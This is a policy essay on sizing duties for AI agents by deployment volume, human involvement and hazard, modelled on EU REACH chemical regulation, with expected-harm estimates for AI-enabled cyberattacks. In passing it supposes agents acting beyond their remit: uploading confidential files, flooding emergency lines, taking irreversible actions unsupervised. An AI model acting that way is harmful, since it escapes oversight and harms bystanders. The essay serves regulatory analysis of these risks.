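These percentages could serve the same purpose as a chemical release factor. At Anthropic's average rate, an agent that made 10 million tool calls a year would take about 80,000 irreversible actions. If people were involved equally often in every kind of action, about 21,600 of those would have no human involvement. But in Anthropic's figures, involvement varies from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. The true number could be much higher or lower, so a regulator would need companies to report irreversible actions without human involvement as a single figure.

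Even the 73% is probably too high. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications, Claude was nearly always right when it classified an action as having no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Involvement can also be minimal. Someone who types a request in the morning and reads the result in the evening is involved, but has not approved any of the actions in between.

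The study has other limits, most of which Anthropic acknowledges. It covers one provider. It looks at each call in isolation, because Anthropic cannot reliably link requests to its API into sessions. An agent that reads a confidential file and then uploads it would appear as two separate and perhaps innocent actions. The study may also understate human oversight, because a customer's staff might review everything an agent does at a later stage that Anthropic never sees. Many of the riskiest-looking calls, including attempts to steal data, were probably security tests, and Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades in its sample took place.

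Sampling by tool call also gives more weight to long jobs. A coding session with 100 calls is 50 times as likely to contribute to the sample as a restaurant booking with two. The 0.8% therefore reflects a great deal of file editing, and could be far too low for an agent that answers a company's customers by email. To protect privacy, Anthropic also left out clusters with too few calls or customers, which is sensible for a public report but could hide the rare, dangerous uses a regulator would be looking for.

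### How far use lags behind capability

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at nearly five hours. In Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns against comparing the time horizon directly with these turn lengths, because a time horizon does not measure how long an agent runs.

The trend is better evidence. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of the 99.9th-percentile turn nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly across model releases, though one would expect it to jump with each new model if capability alone had been holding it down. Inside Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The company concludes that its models can handle more autonomy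 than people give them, and calls the gap a "deployment overhang". The longest turns got somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was growing quickly, so the gap may not close steadily.

If use lags behind capability, exposure can grow a great deal without any change in the model, because people can give an existing agent longer jobs and fewer checks. A law that required an agent to be reassessed only when its developer released a new version would miss this growth. Duties on agents would therefore need to be based on regular reports of use, just as duties under REACH depend on yearly tonnage.

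Annual reports might be too slow. Johnston and colleagues found that weekly active users of Codex grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. At that pace, a product would cross a tenfold band in about seven months. The tasks also got longer. In December 2025, 2.1% of sampled personal-account users sent Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did.

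Agents are also spreading beyond programmers. OpenAI says the number of non-developers using Codex rose 137-fold among individuals and 189-fold in organisations between August 2025 and early June 2026. Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork, is already used for a very different mix of work from Anthropic's API. The Decoder reports that in a sample of 1.2 million Cowork sessions from May 2026, covering more than 600,000 organisations, about half the use was business operations and text-based work, and only a small share was software development. An error in a business process is more likely to reach customers and suppliers than an error in draft code, so the reach of the average tool call may well be rising along with the number of calls.

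It is less clear how much of this activity people supervise. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made around 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, with about 12 for experts and five for novices. The analysis leaves out sessions that run without a person, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity.

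In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Kharazian (2026) looked for unsupervised agents in the token use of business customers of the payments company Ramp. Agents working around the clock would spread their tokens evenly over the week, with about 14% on Sundays. The actual Sunday share of tokens fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to the 6.5% for ordinary card payments. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use.

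The data don't establish that conclusion. As a reader pointed out, customers send most of their complaints on weekdays, so an agent that handled every complaint without human help would still be used less on Sundays. Sunday use can also grow while its share of the total falls. If total use doubled over the period, Sunday use rose by nearly 30%. The reader suggested recording who started each session and who acted on the result. A regulator that wanted to know about conditions of use would have to ask for similar records.

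### Agents that a count would miss

Nearly all of these figures come from the companies that sell the agents. The Next Web criticized the Codex study for this reason, because OpenAI was measuring the success of its own product. A chemical company also reports its own tonnage, but its customers and the customs service hold matching records. The equivalent for agents would be the logs of the businesses that use them, which nobody is yet required to keep in a standard form. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the computing-power thresholds in EU, American and British AI policy and found that they all apply only to training a model, not to running it.

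One agent may use models from several providers. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026) describes companies looking for software that sends easy requests to cheap models and hard ones to powerful models. Suppose a law set a threshold of 10 million tool calls a year, and an airline's booking agent made 4 million through each of three providers. Each provider would see only 4 million calls, although the airline's total of 12 million was over the threshold. This is the same problem as ten importers with 9 tonnes each, except that here one company has the full total. The business that runs the agent should therefore be responsible for counting the calls, with the providers' bills as a check. Someone could still try to evade the count by spreading requests over many accounts, which Ansari lists among the threats to monitoring.

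The use of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is harder to measure. Yearly tonnage limits how much solvent people can release from that year's supply, but running a model doesn't use it up. One copy on a private server could make ten tool calls or ten billion, and its developer would have no way of knowing. Ansari notes that controls which depend on a commercial provider become much less effective once people run models on their own hardware. The law could require a bank to log the activity of an agent it runs itself, as it already requires other records from banks, but a criminal gang would ignore the rule.

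Public signs of popularity are a poor substitute for measured deployment. *AgentPulse* (2026) tried three on 35 agents with public code: bookmarks on the code-sharing site GitHub, installations from a marketplace for programmers' software, and questions on a programming forum. Only 11 of the 35 had anything in the marketplace. Many forum questions may mean that the software is confusing as well as popular.

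Developers can count their own internal use of agents precisely, but hardly anyone outside the company can see it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that internal products don't generate the user reports, press coverage and outside research that public ones do. Internal agents can also have fewer safeguards and wider access, including permission to launch training runs or change a company's experimental code. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers internal use, but Kwon and Casper note that it leaves important trigger words such as "extensively" undefined. Setting a yearly number of tool calls would at least define "extensively".

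The volume of agent activity inside an AI developer can be very large even when the number of users is small. By June 2026, Codex produced 99.8% of the output tokens that OpenAI's staff generated across Codex and ChatGPT, and 28.6% of the staff who used Codex had run five or more agents at the same time during a single week. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. Counting tool calls would capture the volume of this work, which a count of customers would miss. It would still understate the work's reach, because a flaw that an agent introduces into a new model could later affect everyone who uses that model.

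Many of the people exposed to an agent are not its users. A patient may not know that an agent changed her appointment, and someone who receives a mistaken debt notice never agreed to any terms of service. Stein raises the possibility of agents with phone tools flooding emergency lines meant for people, which would expose the callers who couldn't get through. Chemical assessors routinely account for bystanders, for example by estimating how much of a factory's solvent ends up in the local drinking water. The equivalent for agents would be to count the separate people, accounts and organisations that an agent contacts or whose records it changes.

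Most businesses could take that number from their own databases. The main obstacle is privacy, because an inspector verifying the number might have to look through the records of people who never chose to deal with an agent. Anthropic's researchers worked under a similar restriction and could not read the tool calls they were classifying. A hospital could publish only the number of patients whose records its agent had changed, and let an auditor already bound by medical confidentiality check a random sample of those records.

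## When capability and deployment can be multiplied

Legislators who want to sort agents into bands need a rule for combining capability with deployment. Chemical assessors divide exposure by a safe level, but nobody has found a safe level for agents. Legislators could instead estimate how often an agent could cause harm each year, how likely it is to do so each time and how much damage would follow, and then multiply the three figures. The product is the expected harm, or the average harm per year.

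Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use this method for people who misuse AI models. They want AI companies to share a minimum threshold, because each company now words its own differently and outsiders can't compare them. For each type of attack, they calculate:

expected harm = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. The calculation adds up the harm across types of attack, subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI, and multiplies the rest by an exposure factor, which depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 if anyone can use the model through the developer's online service, higher if anyone can download it, and close to 0 if only the developer's staff can use it. In a toxicologist's terms, P and h mostly describe hazard,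 while N and the exposure factor describe exposure.

### Expected harm from cyberattacks

The theft of online accounts shows how the calculation works. Anterola and colleagues assume that there would be 80 million attempts a year without AI and that a very capable public model would add 20%, or 16 million. If 12% of the extra attempts succeed and each success costs $10,000, those attempts add $19.2 billion in harm a year. If AI also raised the success rate of the original 80 million from the assumed 10% to 12%, the harm would increase by another $16 billion a year.

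Ten types of attack together come to $67.9 billion a year for a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The total depends heavily on who can use the model.

| Who can use the model | Exposure relative to public access | Extra harm per year | Range, given the uncertain cost of cybercrime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | 2 | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
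| Anyone, through an online service | 1 | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through an online service with safety filters | 0.58 | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.005 | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Close to 0 | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with $1 billion, a figure from California's SB 53. The comparison is only rough, because the law applies that figure to a single incident, while most of the modelled harm comes from many small ones. To get below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

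Anterola and colleagues call their inputs "author-calibrated priors", meaning plausible values they chose to illustrate the method, and warn that the inputs need independent validation before anyone uses them to decide on a release. They started from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, then chose figures for ten types of attack that add up to it. The ranges in the table reflect only the uncertainty in that starting figure, not the uncertainty in the assumed growth in attacks, which is also a guess. For one type of attack, they obtained a success rate of 60% from a test and 8.4% by multiplying the chances of success at each stage, and they don't resolve the sevenfold difference.

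The total also depends much less on measured capability than on how the model is released. In the capability test, a model tries to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two. The formula gives $67.9 billion for Mythos Preview and $55.9 billion for GPT-5.5. It would still give $49.9 billion for a model that never succeeded, because the test result affects only the attacks by skilled criminals. Restricting the model to vetted customers cuts the total about 200-fold. The verdict on a release therefore depends mainly on the exposure factor, which nobody has measured.

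The exposure factor also varies by type of attacker. For vetted access, Anterola and colleagues set it at 0.001 for unskilled attackers, because identity checks would keep most of them out, and at 0.09 for governments, which can pose as legitimate customers. The average is low because they attribute almost no extra harm to governments. If that assumption is wrong, vetting would offer much less protection than the table shows.

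The proposed threshold is a capability trigger and doesn't depend on any of these dollar figures. A model would cross it by completing the whole simulated attack at least once within a fixed number of trials and a fixed computing budget. The formula helps explain why crossing the threshold matters and which kinds of release need the most scrutiny.

### Why biological risk has no number

Anterola and colleagues tried to apply the same formula to biological weapons, with deaths in place of dollars, and concluded that there was too little evidence. Cyber researchers can compare their estimates with breach reports and known software flaws. For sophisticated modern biological attacks, there is almost no record of attempts, successes or casualties, so all three terms have to come from expert judgment and nobody can check the product against events.

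They also found no capability test that covers the whole process, is accepted by several organisations and isn't already nearly maxed out by current models. The closest candidates are Anthropic's trials comparing people who have a model's help with people who don't. People helped by one model scored 1.82 times as high as those without help. For its successor the figure was 1.97, just short of the company's warning level of 2. A later model seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the results came without confidence intervals, so the apparent rise and fall may both be noise.

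Multiplication also makes the result depend on the hardest stage. If an attacker must succeed at every stage and has a 1% chance at one of them, the overall chance of success cannot exceed 1%, however much AI helps with the others. This limit holds only while that stage stays hard and has no alternative. Anterola and colleagues think some stages do have alternatives, in which case a simple product understates the risk.

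### Using risk estimates to set capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) is an influential defence of basing thresholds on estimated harm. It distinguishes capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do, from risk thresholds, which limit how likely and how severe the harm may be. A risk threshold might require that a model not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than a set number of percentage points.

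Risk thresholds deal directly with what the public cares about. They can also use the same unit for different dangers, so a company doesn't accidentally tolerate a hundred times more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. A company that has to state its limit before seeing the results will also find it harder to argue afterwards that whatever it found was acceptable.

The main objection is that the estimates are unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, and knowledge is split between companies, which understand their models, and governments, which have intelligence about attackers. A limit on estimated risk also gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest making low estimates harder to engineer by having different assessors judge different stages of an attack. They recommend that companies define an acceptable risk, work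 out which capabilities would exceed it, and make most decisions by testing for those capabilities. Risk estimates should inform the capability thresholds but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve.

Progress since then has been mostly in method. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) developed the six-step procedure that Anterola and colleagues adapted. Experts first estimate the harm without AI, then how each part of the calculation would change if attackers had a model able to solve a particular test problem. A computer draws thousands of values from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the total. To check whether reviewers would notice mistakes, the researchers secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested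 only one expert, and spotting a planted error is easier than knowing the right value. The procedure is also slow, since a single risk model can take each expert up to a month of part-time work.

Companies have been slower to adopt numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework a score of 10% on whether it states risk tolerance with probabilities. In the framework, the company defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't state the probability at which it would find the risk of such harm unacceptable.

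*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best method. The models' predictions can't yet be checked against outcomes because the catastrophes they describe haven't happened. It therefore still seems right to let the estimates inform thresholds but not determine them, as Koessler and colleagues advise.

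### What multiplication assumes

Even with good data, multiplying an average number of actions by an average chance of failure and an average harm can mislead. The method works well if:

- failures are independent of each other;
- harm rises in proportion to use;
- an agent's capability doesn't change how much people use it, or how.

Suppose 1,000 companies each run a copy of the same agent, and each copy has a 1% chance per year of a failure that costs $1 million. If the failures are independent, about ten companies suffer one each year, and a year with more than 25 is extremely rare. If every copy shares one flaw, nothing happens in 99 years out of 100, and in the remaining year all 1,000 fail together at a cost of $1 billion. Multiplying the expected harm per copy by the number of copies gives $10 million a year in both cases, which is the right average but doesn't show how bad the worst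 year would be.

The average can also be wrong. If one hospital's booking agent fails, other hospitals can take its patients, but not if every hospital's agent fails on the same morning. The harm is then greater than 1,000 separate failures would cause.

Stages of a task can depend on each other too. Suppose a new model is equally likely to be good at both steps of a task (a 90% chance of success at each) or bad at both (a 10% chance at each). Its chance of completing the task is 41%, because a model that is good at one step is also good at the other. Multiplying the average chance for each step, 50%, would give only 25%. Jackson and colleagues expect real capabilities to be correlated, and write that the usual assumption of independence "is rarely justified".

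An assessor can correct for this by estimating the chance of success at each stage given success at the earlier ones. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) explores a more general remedy, the Bayesian network, which is a diagram of how some factors affect the probabilities of others. These networks need a lot of data because the number of possible relationships grows quickly. Five factors form ten pairs that might be related, and ten factors form 45. Standard networks also can't represent loops, such as attackers and defenders responding to each other.

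The assumption that harm is proportional to use worked for the household cleaner, whose risk ratio rose in proportion to its tonnage. It may not hold for agents, because the people and software they encounter adapt. Suppose 1% of an agent's first 10,000 fraudulent emails succeed, after which filters begin to block them and the success rate falls to 0.1%. A million emails would deceive about 1,090 people, whereas multiplying the initial rate by a million would predict 10,000.

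Anterola and colleagues leave defensive uses of AI out of their main estimate. When they assumed that defenders would prevent three quarters of the extra harm from common attacks, the total for public access fell from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion.

Harm can also grow faster than use. A benefits office that can answer 1,000 messages a day and normally receives 900 could handle 100 more a day from people's agents. If the agents sent 1,100 a day instead, the backlog would grow by 1,000 messages every day, and some claimants would wait months for money they needed that week.

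The least realistic assumption is that greater capability doesn't change how an agent is used. Suppose an agent pays 10,000 invoices a year and gets 2% wrong, and a clerk catches nine out of ten of the mistakes. About 20 wrong payments go out. The company then buys a better agent that gets only 0.5% wrong. Because the new agent is more reliable, the company gives it 100,000 invoices and moves the clerk to another job. Now 500 wrong payments go out, 25 times as many as before, even though the new agent's error rate is a quarter of the old one's. Anthropic found that experienced users let its coding agent run without approval more often, which suggests that this case isn't far-fetched.

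Attackers respond to capability as well. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more people would probably attempt an attack if it became more likely to succeed, and that their model doesn't include this link. Anterola and colleagues note that if agents carried out attacks without human help, the number of attempts might depend on the agents' capabilities rather than the number of attackers.

These problems are much smaller when a regulator looks back at a year of routine work. The 500 wrong payments are 0.5% of 100,000 regardless of why the volume grew, and the company can look up what each one cost. Multiplication is therefore a reasonable way to summarise errors that are frequent, similar and separately measurable. It is much less reliable for forecasting a new agent's effects on the world or estimating disasters that nobody has seen.

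### Three agents with the same expected harm

Even if the figures are correct and none of these problems arises, equal products can call for different duties. For example, three hypothetical agents each have an expected harm of $1 million a year. One processes card payments for shops, one approves business loans, and one adjusts the gates of a large dam.

| Agent | Actions per year | Chance of failure per action | Harm per failure | Failures per year | Expected harm per action |
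|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | 10<sup>9</sup> | 10<sup>-6</sup> | $1,000 | 1,000 | $0.001 |
| Business loans | 10<sup>6</sup> | 10<sup>-5</sup> | $100,000 | 10 | $1 |
| Dam gates | 10<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>-6</sup> | $1 billion | 0.001 | $1,000 |

A rule that a person must approve every action, at $5 per approval, would cost $5 billion a year for the payment agent, $5 million for the loan agent and $5,000 for the dam agent. Approval can't prevent more than $1 million of expected harm for any of the three, so the rule makes sense only for the dam agent. The bank might still have someone check its largest loans. Even a regulator who cared only about averages would treat the three agents differently, because the expected harm of a single action differs by a factor of a million.

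The agents also differ in how quickly anyone could discover an error in the figures. The payment agent fails nearly three times a day, so its operator would notice within weeks if the failure rate doubled. The loan agent fails only about ten times a year, so it might take a year or more to confirm that its rate had doubled.

The dam agent is expected to cause a disaster once in 1,000 years. If its true failure rate were 100 times the estimate, the expected harm would be $100 million a year and a disaster would happen about once a decade. The operator would still have a 37% chance of seeing none in the first ten years, and might take the clean record as proof of safety. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure, or 3,000 years of the agent's normal work. They could run a simulator instead, but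 they would have to trust it to reproduce the rare conditions in which the agent fails.

A duty to compensate victims would work for the payment company, which can treat $1 million a year as a business expense. The dam's operator would pay nothing in most years and could go bankrupt in the year of the disaster, leaving victims without most of the compensation they were owed. The operator should therefore have to prevent the failure, for example by fitting a mechanical stop that keeps the gates from opening too far whatever the agent does.

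Some regulators deliberately treat one large accident as worse than many small ones with the same total harm. Koessler and colleagues cite the Dutch nuclear limit, under which the yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 × N people may not exceed 10<sup>-5</sup> ÷ N<sup>2</sup>. The limit is one in 100,000 for ten deaths and one in 10 million for 100 deaths, so the permitted probability falls a hundredfold when the number of deaths rises tenfold.

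If legislators applied the same slope to money, and considered the loan agent's ten failures a year barely acceptable, the dam agent would be allowed to cause a disaster at most once in 10 million years. Its estimated rate is 10,000 times higher. But regulators disagree about how strict to be. Koessler and colleagues report that the accepted yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries. No formula can settle that choice, because it depends on how much a society is willing to pay to avoid a catastrophe.

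### A grid in place of a product

Legislators could instead draw a grid, with levels of hazard along one side and ranges of use along the other, and set a duty for each square separately. Workplace safety specialists call this control banding. According to *Managing Nanomaterials in the Workplace by Using the Control Banding Approach*, drug companies developed the method so that staff could safely handle new chemicals that had little or no toxicity data.

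The best-known version for ordinary employers is *COSHH essentials* (1999), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive. An employer uses the warnings on the supplier's safety data sheet to place the chemical in a hazard group, then notes whether the job uses a small, medium or large amount and how easily the chemical gets into the air as dust or vapour. For each combination, a grid shows which of four approaches to use: general ventilation, extraction at the source, an enclosed process, or specialist advice. *Developing a Semi-Quantitative Occupational Risk Prediction Model for Chemical Exposures* describes how the International Labour Organization later produced a similar toolkit for use in other countries.

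The grid is still based on a ratio, although the employer doesn't have to calculate it. HSE explains that if workers might breathe in 100 times the benchmark level, the controls have to perform much better than if they might breathe in twice that level. *Review of human health exposure assessment frameworks in the United States* classes control banding as risk management, not exposure assessment, because it produces a recommended control. A law on agents would need to produce the same kind of result, since a company has to know what to do.

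Grids also take few resources to use. *A control banding method for chemical risk assessment in occupational settings* notes that a firm may handle thousands of chemical products and lack the time, money and skill to measure exposure to each. A town council with a dozen agents would be in a similar position. It could ask the developer how capable each agent was and count the agent's actions in its own logs, but it couldn't hire a panel of experts for a month to assess each one.

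The main advantage is that the three agents needn't have the same duties just because their products are equal. Legislators could require error monitoring in the square for frequent, minor failures and advance approval in the square for rare, enormous ones. They could use the expected-harm formula to help draw the boundaries, much as Koessler and colleagues would use it to help set capability thresholds. Rough estimates may be enough for this. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models can disagree about the yearly damage and still rank possible safeguards in the same order. If the models also agreed on which agents were more dangerous, legislators could place the agents on a grid without knowing the exact damage.

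Sorting agents into bands loses precision. If each band covers a tenfold range, two agents in the same square can differ almost a hundredfold in expected harm. Bands can also rank agents in the wrong order. Suppose one hazard band runs from $0.10 to $1 of expected harm per action and the next from $1 to $10. An agent that makes 9 million actions a year at $0.90 each has an expected harm of $8.1 million. One that makes 1.1 million actions at $1.10 each has an expected harm of only about $1.2 million, but it would be in the stricter hazard band.

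*Review and Improvement of Chemical Hazard Risk Management* compared a Korean control-banding tool with workplace measurements. The tool overestimated exposure in every band, which errs on the side of safety, but workers in the higher exposure bands didn't have higher exposures. A regulator can correct for a tool that overestimates everything by loosening all the controls, but if the tool ranks workplaces in the wrong order, some will pay for protection they don't need while others get too little. A scheme for AI agents would need similar checks against incident records.

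Squares on a grid can't be added together, either. American regulators used to apply separate limits of 30 in a million to the risks of debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which they could do because the limits were numbers in the same unit. A company with 40 agents in the second-lowest square couldn't calculate its total risk this way.

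Some hazards may not belong on the grid. HSE's *Coshh* page says that COSHH Essentials doesn't cover lead, asbestos, pesticides or gases, among other things, and that employers must assess the risks from these by other means.

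## Hazards that trigger duties at any volume

REACH bans asbestos fibres in any quantity, with a few narrow exemptions. According to the European Commission, such restrictions can apply to any substance, including those that don't have to be registered. EU law gives hazard priority over volume for several kinds of chemical, and the reasons also bear on whether some AI agents should carry duties before many people use them.

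### Substances of very high concern

Article 57 of *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* lists the criteria that can make a chemical a "substance of very high concern", none of which refers to tonnage. The list covers substances that cause cancer, genetic mutations or reproductive harm, if they are known to do so in people (category 1A) or probably do (category 1B). It also covers substances that are persistent, bioaccumulative (they build up in living things) and toxic, or very persistent and very bioaccumulative. Authorities can add others case by case, such as chemicals that disrupt hormones, if there is scientific evidence of probable serious effects that raise an equivalent level of concern.

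Substances on this list, which had 253 entries in February 2026, are candidates for authorisation. If the Commission decides that a substance needs authorisation, it sets a date after which nobody may sell or use it without permission. Suppose a plating workshop uses 300 kilograms a year of a carcinogen that needs authorisation. That is far below the one-tonne threshold for registration, but after the date the workshop must stop using the carcinogen unless it or its supplier has an authorisation for that use.

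What an applicant must prove depends on whether the substance has a safe level of exposure. If it does, the Commission must grant permission once the applicant shows that exposure stays below that level. For carcinogens without a threshold and the persistent substances on the list, the applicant must instead show that the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. Every authorisation comes up for review after a set period, and its holder must keep exposure as low as is technically and practically possible.

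Persistent substances trigger duties at any volume because they accumulate. If factories release one tonne a year of a chemical that never breaks down, the environment contains 50 tonnes after 50 years. If half of the chemical present breaks down each month, the amount levels off at about 120 kilograms. One year's tonnage is therefore a poor guide to long-term exposure to a persistent substance. The Commission warns that PFAS would remain in people and the environment for generations even if all releases stopped tomorrow. A very persistent and very bioaccumulative substance can qualify under Article 57 even if nobody has shown that it is toxic, because it could be too late to remove the substance by the time toxicologists found an effect.

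Volume still affects the order in which ECHA acts. The agency normally gives priority to substances that are persistent, have widely dispersed uses or have high volumes, and it takes account of how many applications it can handle. A low-volume carcinogen can therefore wait years on the list. The authorisation rules also exempt scientific research, and DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurance body, notes that a company needs authorisation to use or sell a listed substance but not to manufacture it.

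### Bans without a detailed exposure calculation

Under the generic risk approach, the EU restricts a whole class of hazard across a broad group of uses, without calculating exposure for each use. For example, entry 29 of ECHA's *Annex XVII to REACH* bars companies from supplying category 1A and 1B mutagens to the general public, alone or in mixtures above a set concentration. Neighbouring entries do the same for carcinogens and substances toxic to reproduction. When the EU classifies another substance in these categories, the Commission adds it to the ban almost automatically.

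Such bans rest on an assumption about exposure, although people often describe them as based on hazard alone. The European Commission's *Criteria and procedure for the implementation of Article 68(2) of REACH* (2014) justifies them by consumers' potential exposure, "even if in some cases theoretical", to substances they can buy. Someone who buys a tin of solvent may use it in a closed room without gloves, and the supplier can do little to prevent this.

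The Commission did not extend the automatic ban to finished articles, because some do not expose consumers to the substances they contain. Gallium arsenide sealed inside a transistor does not reach the device's owner, and borates bound into glass stay there. Before using the simplified procedure for an article, the Commission checks whether it can rule out consumer exposure on technical grounds. It has used the procedure for certain carcinogens in rubber and plastic, and for 33 CMR substances in clothing, textiles and footwear. People can absorb those 33 substances through the skin or breathe them in as dust.

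ChemSec, an environmental organisation that supports the approach, likewise describes it in its June 2026 paper *Hazard and risk in EU chemicals legislation* as combining intrinsic hazards with "concern about exposure". Regulators assume exposure for a whole class of uses instead of estimating it for each use.

The Commission had planned to extend these bans. According to Keller and Heckman's *Hazard*, a law firm's article from early 2023, the proposal would have covered professional as well as consumer uses and added hormone disruptors and several kinds of persistent substance. It would have allowed exemptions only for uses "essential" to society. The proposal was part of the REACH revision that the Commission dropped in April 2026. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* reports that chemical industry groups supported the decision and civil society organisations opposed it. In June,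 EEB and HEAL (2026), two networks of environmental and health groups, asked the Commission for other measures against the most harmful chemicals.

### ChemSec and Cefic

The dispute is largely about what regulators should do while exposure data are poor. ChemSec argues that nobody can reliably estimate exposure to a chemical from its production to its disposal, and that authorities do not know where all hazardous chemicals are used. It adds that many of the worst substances have no safe level, and that detailed assessments consume resources while exposure continues.

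Its main example is bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. The European Food Safety Authority set a tolerable daily intake of 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight in 2006. According to ChemSec, it cut that limit tenfold in 2015 and a further 20,000-fold in 2023. Someone who took in one microgram per kilogram a day would have had a risk ratio of 0.02 under the 2006 limit, an apparently comfortable margin of safety, and 4,000 under the 2023 limit.

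Cefic, the European chemical industry's trade association, wants regulators to examine exposure earlier and in more detail. Its *Action 2* proposes that authorities rank substances by their hazards, the likelihood and level of exposure, and the controls already in place. They would then collect better data from the companies that use the substances before choosing a measure. Where a factory can control exposure, Cefic would normally have authorities rely on workplace and industrial emissions law, and restrict the substance under REACH only if those laws were not enough. A ban based on hazard could end a well-contained use that harms nobody, and the replacement might be worse.

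Cefic cites the handling of five cobalt salts as evidence that the present system is unpredictable. ECHA recommended the salts for authorisation in 2011, but in 2017 the Commission asked for a restriction instead. In 2021 the Commission decided on a workplace exposure limit, which it had not adopted when Cefic wrote. A better analysis at the start might have avoided these changes of course. But the case also supports ChemSec's complaint about delay, because workers spent those ten years without the new protection.

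ChemSec also claims that the EU has never acted too early or too forcefully on a harmful chemical. This is weak evidence, because people rarely find out that a ban was unnecessary. Once the product is gone, nobody records the benefits people would have had from it.

ChemSec and Cefic are closer on the extreme cases than their slogans suggest. ChemSec accepts that a detailed assessment might work in a sealed environment where all the exposure routes are known, and Cefic's ranking includes hazard. ChemSec's case is stronger for consumer products, which are hard to control once sold, while Cefic's is stronger for closed industrial processes. The Commission's 2024 restriction on one group of PFAS roughly follows this division, covering rain jackets, pizza boxes and waterproofing sprays but not semiconductors or batteries.

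Regulators cannot assess every substance separately. EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026) reports 11 restrictions adopted since 2022. Cefic reports that ECHA has identified about 700 substances that might need further action. At the pace of restrictions since 2022, restricting all 700 one at a time would take more than 200 years.

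### Safety reports for small volumes of known carcinogens

REACH bans the sale of known carcinogens to consumers at any volume, but it requires a chemical safety report only from 10 tonnes a year. A company with 9 tonnes a year of a known carcinogen therefore does not have to write one for its industrial customers. Both the EU and Britain have considered closing this gap for CMR substances in categories 1A and 1B.

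The British government's review, *Investigation of the need for CSAs and CSRs for substances* (2023), found 262 such substances in the 1 to 10 tonne band. For 206 of them, other companies' registrations at higher volumes would already supply some of the information, so a new assessment would cost about £13,500. The other 56 were only in the lowest band, and would cost an average of £17,185 each. More than half of that would pay for estimating exposure and characterising the risk. Assessing all 262 would cost about £3.7 million.

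The European Commission's *Review of certain provisions of Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2020) reached similar figures three years before the British review, which took its unit costs from the Commission's.

| | European Commission, 2020 | Britain, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| CMR substances at 1 to 10 tonnes | 294 | 262 |
| Only in that band | 85 | 56 |
| Average cost per substance | Just under €17,000 for suppliers and customers together | £17,185 if only in the band, about £13,500 otherwise |
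| Total cost | About €5 million | About £3.7 million |
| Treatment of benefits | Calculated how much benefit would cover the cost | Described but not quantified |
| Result | Recommended extending the duty | Proposed no change |

The British reviewers expected the reports to bring better controls and some protection of health, but they had no data to show that the reports would prevent particular illnesses, and they could not separate the reports' effect from that of existing workplace rules. They also did not want to settle the question while the government was redesigning registration as a whole. They therefore postponed the decision without finding that the costs exceeded the benefits.

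The Commission lacked the same data but estimated how many illnesses the reports would have to prevent to be worth €5 million. Using standard estimates of what people would pay to avoid each outcome, the answer was two premature deaths or 13 cancers across all 294 substances. With the same values and 85 pence to the euro, the British break-even point would be about one death or 11 cancers.

A low break-even point doesn't prove that the reports would prevent even one cancer. The Commission also argued that customers would save money because they would do less of the assessment themselves. It calculated that the reports would pay for themselves if each affected customer saved €1,261, and estimated that a customer's own assessment would cost €1,500 or more. The margin is fairly small, and the €1,500 comes from expert judgement. Still, the Commission's break-even question is more useful when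 harm is severe and hard to trace, since a regulator that waits for measured benefits may wait indefinitely.

The Commission called the extension "highly recommendable", but it would require amending Article 14, and the Commission has abandoned the revision that could have made that change.

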